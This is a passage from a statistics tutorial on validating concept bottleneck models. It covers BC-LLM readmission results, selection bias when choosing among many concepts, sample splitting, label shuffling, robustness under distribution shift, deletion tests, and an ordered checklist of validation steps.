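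The second test used real outcomes. A hospital had a model that used laboratory values and similar records to predict whether heart-failure patients would be readmitted. BC-LLM was trained on 1,000 patients and added four concepts from the clinical notes. On 500 other patients, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.64, while two other ways of generating concepts with a language model scored 0.59. The 95% interval for BC-LLM runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement could be due to chance.

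"History of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sets and "substance dependence" in 6%, another case where it makes sense to count related concepts together as a cluster. These shares are also rough, because Feng and colleagues keep only about the last 20 sets, and each differs from the one before by at most one concept.

With five concepts and five passes, BC-LLM makes 25 calls per text, plus one for the keyphrases. That is about half the 50 calls needed to ask about a fixed pool of 500 concepts in batches of ten.

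### Separating selection from testing

The best of many useless concepts looks informative on the texts used to choose it. Recall that a useless concept's correlation with the label has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$ on $n$ texts. Let $p$ be the chance that one useless concept lands more than $z$ standard deviations from zero. The chance that all $m$ of them stay closer is $(1-p)^m$, if they are independent. For 500 concepts this equals one half when $p=0.0014$, which corresponds to $z=3.2$. On 200 texts, the typical largest correlation is therefore

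$$\frac{3.2}{\sqrt{200}}\approx 0.23.$$

An ordinary significance test would give this concept a p-value of 0.0014. If half the reviews are positive and half get a yes for the concept, the concept alone would classify 61% of them correctly, but only 50% of new reviews.

Several useless concepts together look even better. If we keep the ten most highly correlated of the 500 and fit a linear head on the same 200 texts, they typically appear to explain a little over a quarter of the label's variance.

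The remedy is to select the concepts on one part of the texts, then fit their weights and test them on the other. The second part had no influence on the choice, so ordinary tests are valid again. With ten concepts, a stricter significance level, such as 0.5% instead of 5%, is still sensible because there are ten chances of a false alarm.

The weights, like the p-values, should be computed on texts that weren't used to select the concepts. Suppose the true correlation between breakfast and satisfaction is 0.10, but breakfast is selected only if its measured correlation exceeds 0.20. Whenever it is selected, the estimate is more than twice the true value. Refitting on the same texts doesn't remove this bias.

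Any example texts the language model saw while writing concepts belong in the selection part of the data. BC-LLM applies the same principle within each step by proposing a concept from one half of the texts and evaluating it on the other. However, each step draws a new random half, so every text eventually influences the final sets of concepts, and only texts kept out of the whole procedure can give an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

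Splitting 200 texts and selecting on 100 of them raises the typical largest chance correlation from 0.23 to 0.32, which would hide all but the strongest concepts. An alternative is to shuffle the labels and repeat the entire selection, perhaps 100 times. This shows how good a fit the procedure finds when the labels are unrelated to the texts. If the real labels give a clearly better fit than almost all the shuffled ones, the selected set contains some real information about the labels, although the test doesn't show which concepts provide it. Shuffling uses every text and needs no new language-model answers.

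### When the data changes

A concept can pass all these tests and still fail on texts that differ from the training data. The most direct evidence comes from images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) applied ten kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and missing pixels, to ImageNet and bird photographs at five levels of severity.

At the highest level, the top-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images, depending on the model, and in 89% to 100% of bird photographs. Accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 75–78% to 16–29%. The models still gave an explanation for every prediction, so a user would have had no obvious warning.

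Some concepts moved much more than others. Zhang and colleagues measured each concept's average absolute change in score,

$$d_j=\text{average of }\big|s_j(\text{damaged image})-s_j(\text{clean image})\big|,$$

over all the types and levels of damage. They kept the concepts with the smallest changes and trained a new head on clean images. On moderately damaged images, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet. The gains on the birds were larger:

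| Model | Concepts kept | Damaged images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, concepts from image crops | 256 of 1,024 | +9.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Label-free | 206 of 329 | +3.2 points | −0.4 points |
| Post-hoc | 84 of 112 | +1.8 points | −1.6 points |

Random subsets of the same size always did worse than the full set, so the gains came from which concepts were kept. The biggest gain only took DCBM from 35.1% to 44.6%, far below its 75.8% on clean images. Zhang and colleagues used artificially damaged images and a single image encoder, so the size of the gains may not carry over to real camera faults.

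The same measurement is easy to make on text by paraphrasing a few hundred reviews, adding spelling mistakes to them, or translating them into another language and back, then asking the selected questions again. For yes/no answers, $d_j$ is the share that change.

A concept that almost never applies will look stable because its answer is almost always no. Zhang and colleagues met a related problem on the birds, where the post-hoc model's scores had no common scale, so they divided each concept's change by its standard deviation. In a fictional example, "says the staff were friendly" applies to 40% of reviews, and rewording changes the answer for 4% of reviews, giving a relative change of 0.04/0.49 = 0.08. "Suggests that the staff went out of their way" applies to 10%, and rewording changes the answer for 6%. Its relative change is 0.06/0.30 = 0.20, so it is much more sensitive to wording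 than the first concept.

A concept's relationship with the label can vary across the data even when its scores are stable. "Mentions the pool" may be easy to detect in every review but predict satisfaction only at resorts. Comparing the weights of heads fitted separately to different types of hotel or different years can reveal this, and a change of sign is a reason to examine the concept more closely.

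### Deleting concepts and reading the texts

Deletion tests show how much the model depends on each concept. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) ranks the concepts by how much masking each one changes the score of the correct class. It then removes the concepts in that order and plots the accuracy. A second curve starts with all the concepts masked and restores them one at a time. If the model depends on a small set of concepts, accuracy falls quickly on the first curve and recovers quickly on the second. Slow changes in accuracy mean that many small contributions determine the predictions, so a short explanation would leave most of them out.

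With yes/no scores, setting a concept to zero means scoring it "no", which is also evidence. Replacing the score with the concept's average avoids this.

Deleting one concept at a time can be misleading if there are near-duplicates. Here is what happens to R² when we delete concepts from a hotel model with A, B and C, and refit the rest:

| Deleted | R² | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | |
| A: friendly staff | 0.453 | 0.026 |
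| B: good service | 0.473 | 0.006 |
| C: clean room | 0.368 | 0.111 |
| A and B | 0.203 | 0.277 |

A and B look almost worthless when deleted separately, but together they matter more than twice as much as C. It is therefore best to try deleting whole clusters as well as single concepts.

A large loss shows that the model uses a concept, but the concept may still be a shortcut, standing in for something else that happens to go with the label. A person has to look for such shortcuts. In one of Wang and Paschke's examples, their tree correctly classified a picture of the clean and jerk, a weightlifting move, with 98.8% probability. Accuracy could not have revealed a problem, but one of the top three concepts at the first branch was "child-sized cleaning tool". They suspect that the word "clean" in the class name is responsible.

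For text, a person can read about 25 reviews in which deleting the concept changes the prediction and 25 others in which the concept was marked as present. For each review, they decide whether the concept really applies and whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction. "Mentions the pool" would usually apply, but it would often be a poor reason for the prediction.

Reviewing only the concepts' names can also be informative if the reviewers don't know which method produced each one. Feng and colleagues mixed the concepts from several methods and asked four clinicians to rate their relevance to readmission from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and those of the other methods averaged 2.1 or less. However, this kind of review can't detect scoring errors, because reviewers don't see how the language model applied the concepts.

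If reviewers answer the questions themselves on a sample of texts, their answers can also reveal leakage. Alshami and colleagues use the measure

$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(c;y)-I(c^*;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $c$ is the model's score, $c^*$ the true answer, $y$ the label, $I$ mutual information and $H(y)$ the entropy of the label. If a language model calls the room clean in any enthusiastic review, as in the earlier example, its answers carry more information about satisfaction than the reviewers' answers do, and the measure is above zero.

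### The order of the checks

The split has to come first, because nobody can undo the use of a text. The others are easiest to run from cheapest to most expensive:

1. **Set texts aside before selection.** One part is for fitting and testing the weights, and another for the final accuracy. If selection has already used every text, collect new ones or present the weights as descriptions of the sample.
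2. **Shuffle the labels and repeat the selection.** If the real labels don't give a clearly better fit, use more texts or a smaller pool.
3. **Resample.** When a cluster is stable but its wording changes, keep the clearest wording. When the whole cluster is unstable, remove it unless there is an independent reason to trust it.
4. **Run the random-concept control.** If random concepts do nearly as well, reduce the budget or replace embedding scores with yes/no answers. Check too that the scorer never had access to the label.
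5. **Delete concepts and clusters, and read the affected texts.** Rewrite a question if the answers are wrong. Remove the concept if the answers are right but it is a shortcut, even if accuracy falls.
6. **Score altered texts and texts from other sources.** Replace a sensitive concept with a more stable one from the same cluster if there is one. If a weight changes sign between groups, fit separate weights or limit the model to the group it was built for.

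Any change to the set of concepts requires refitting the weights and repeating any checks it could affect. The texts reserved for measuring final accuracy should stay unused until the set is final, because using them to choose between versions would make them part of the selection.
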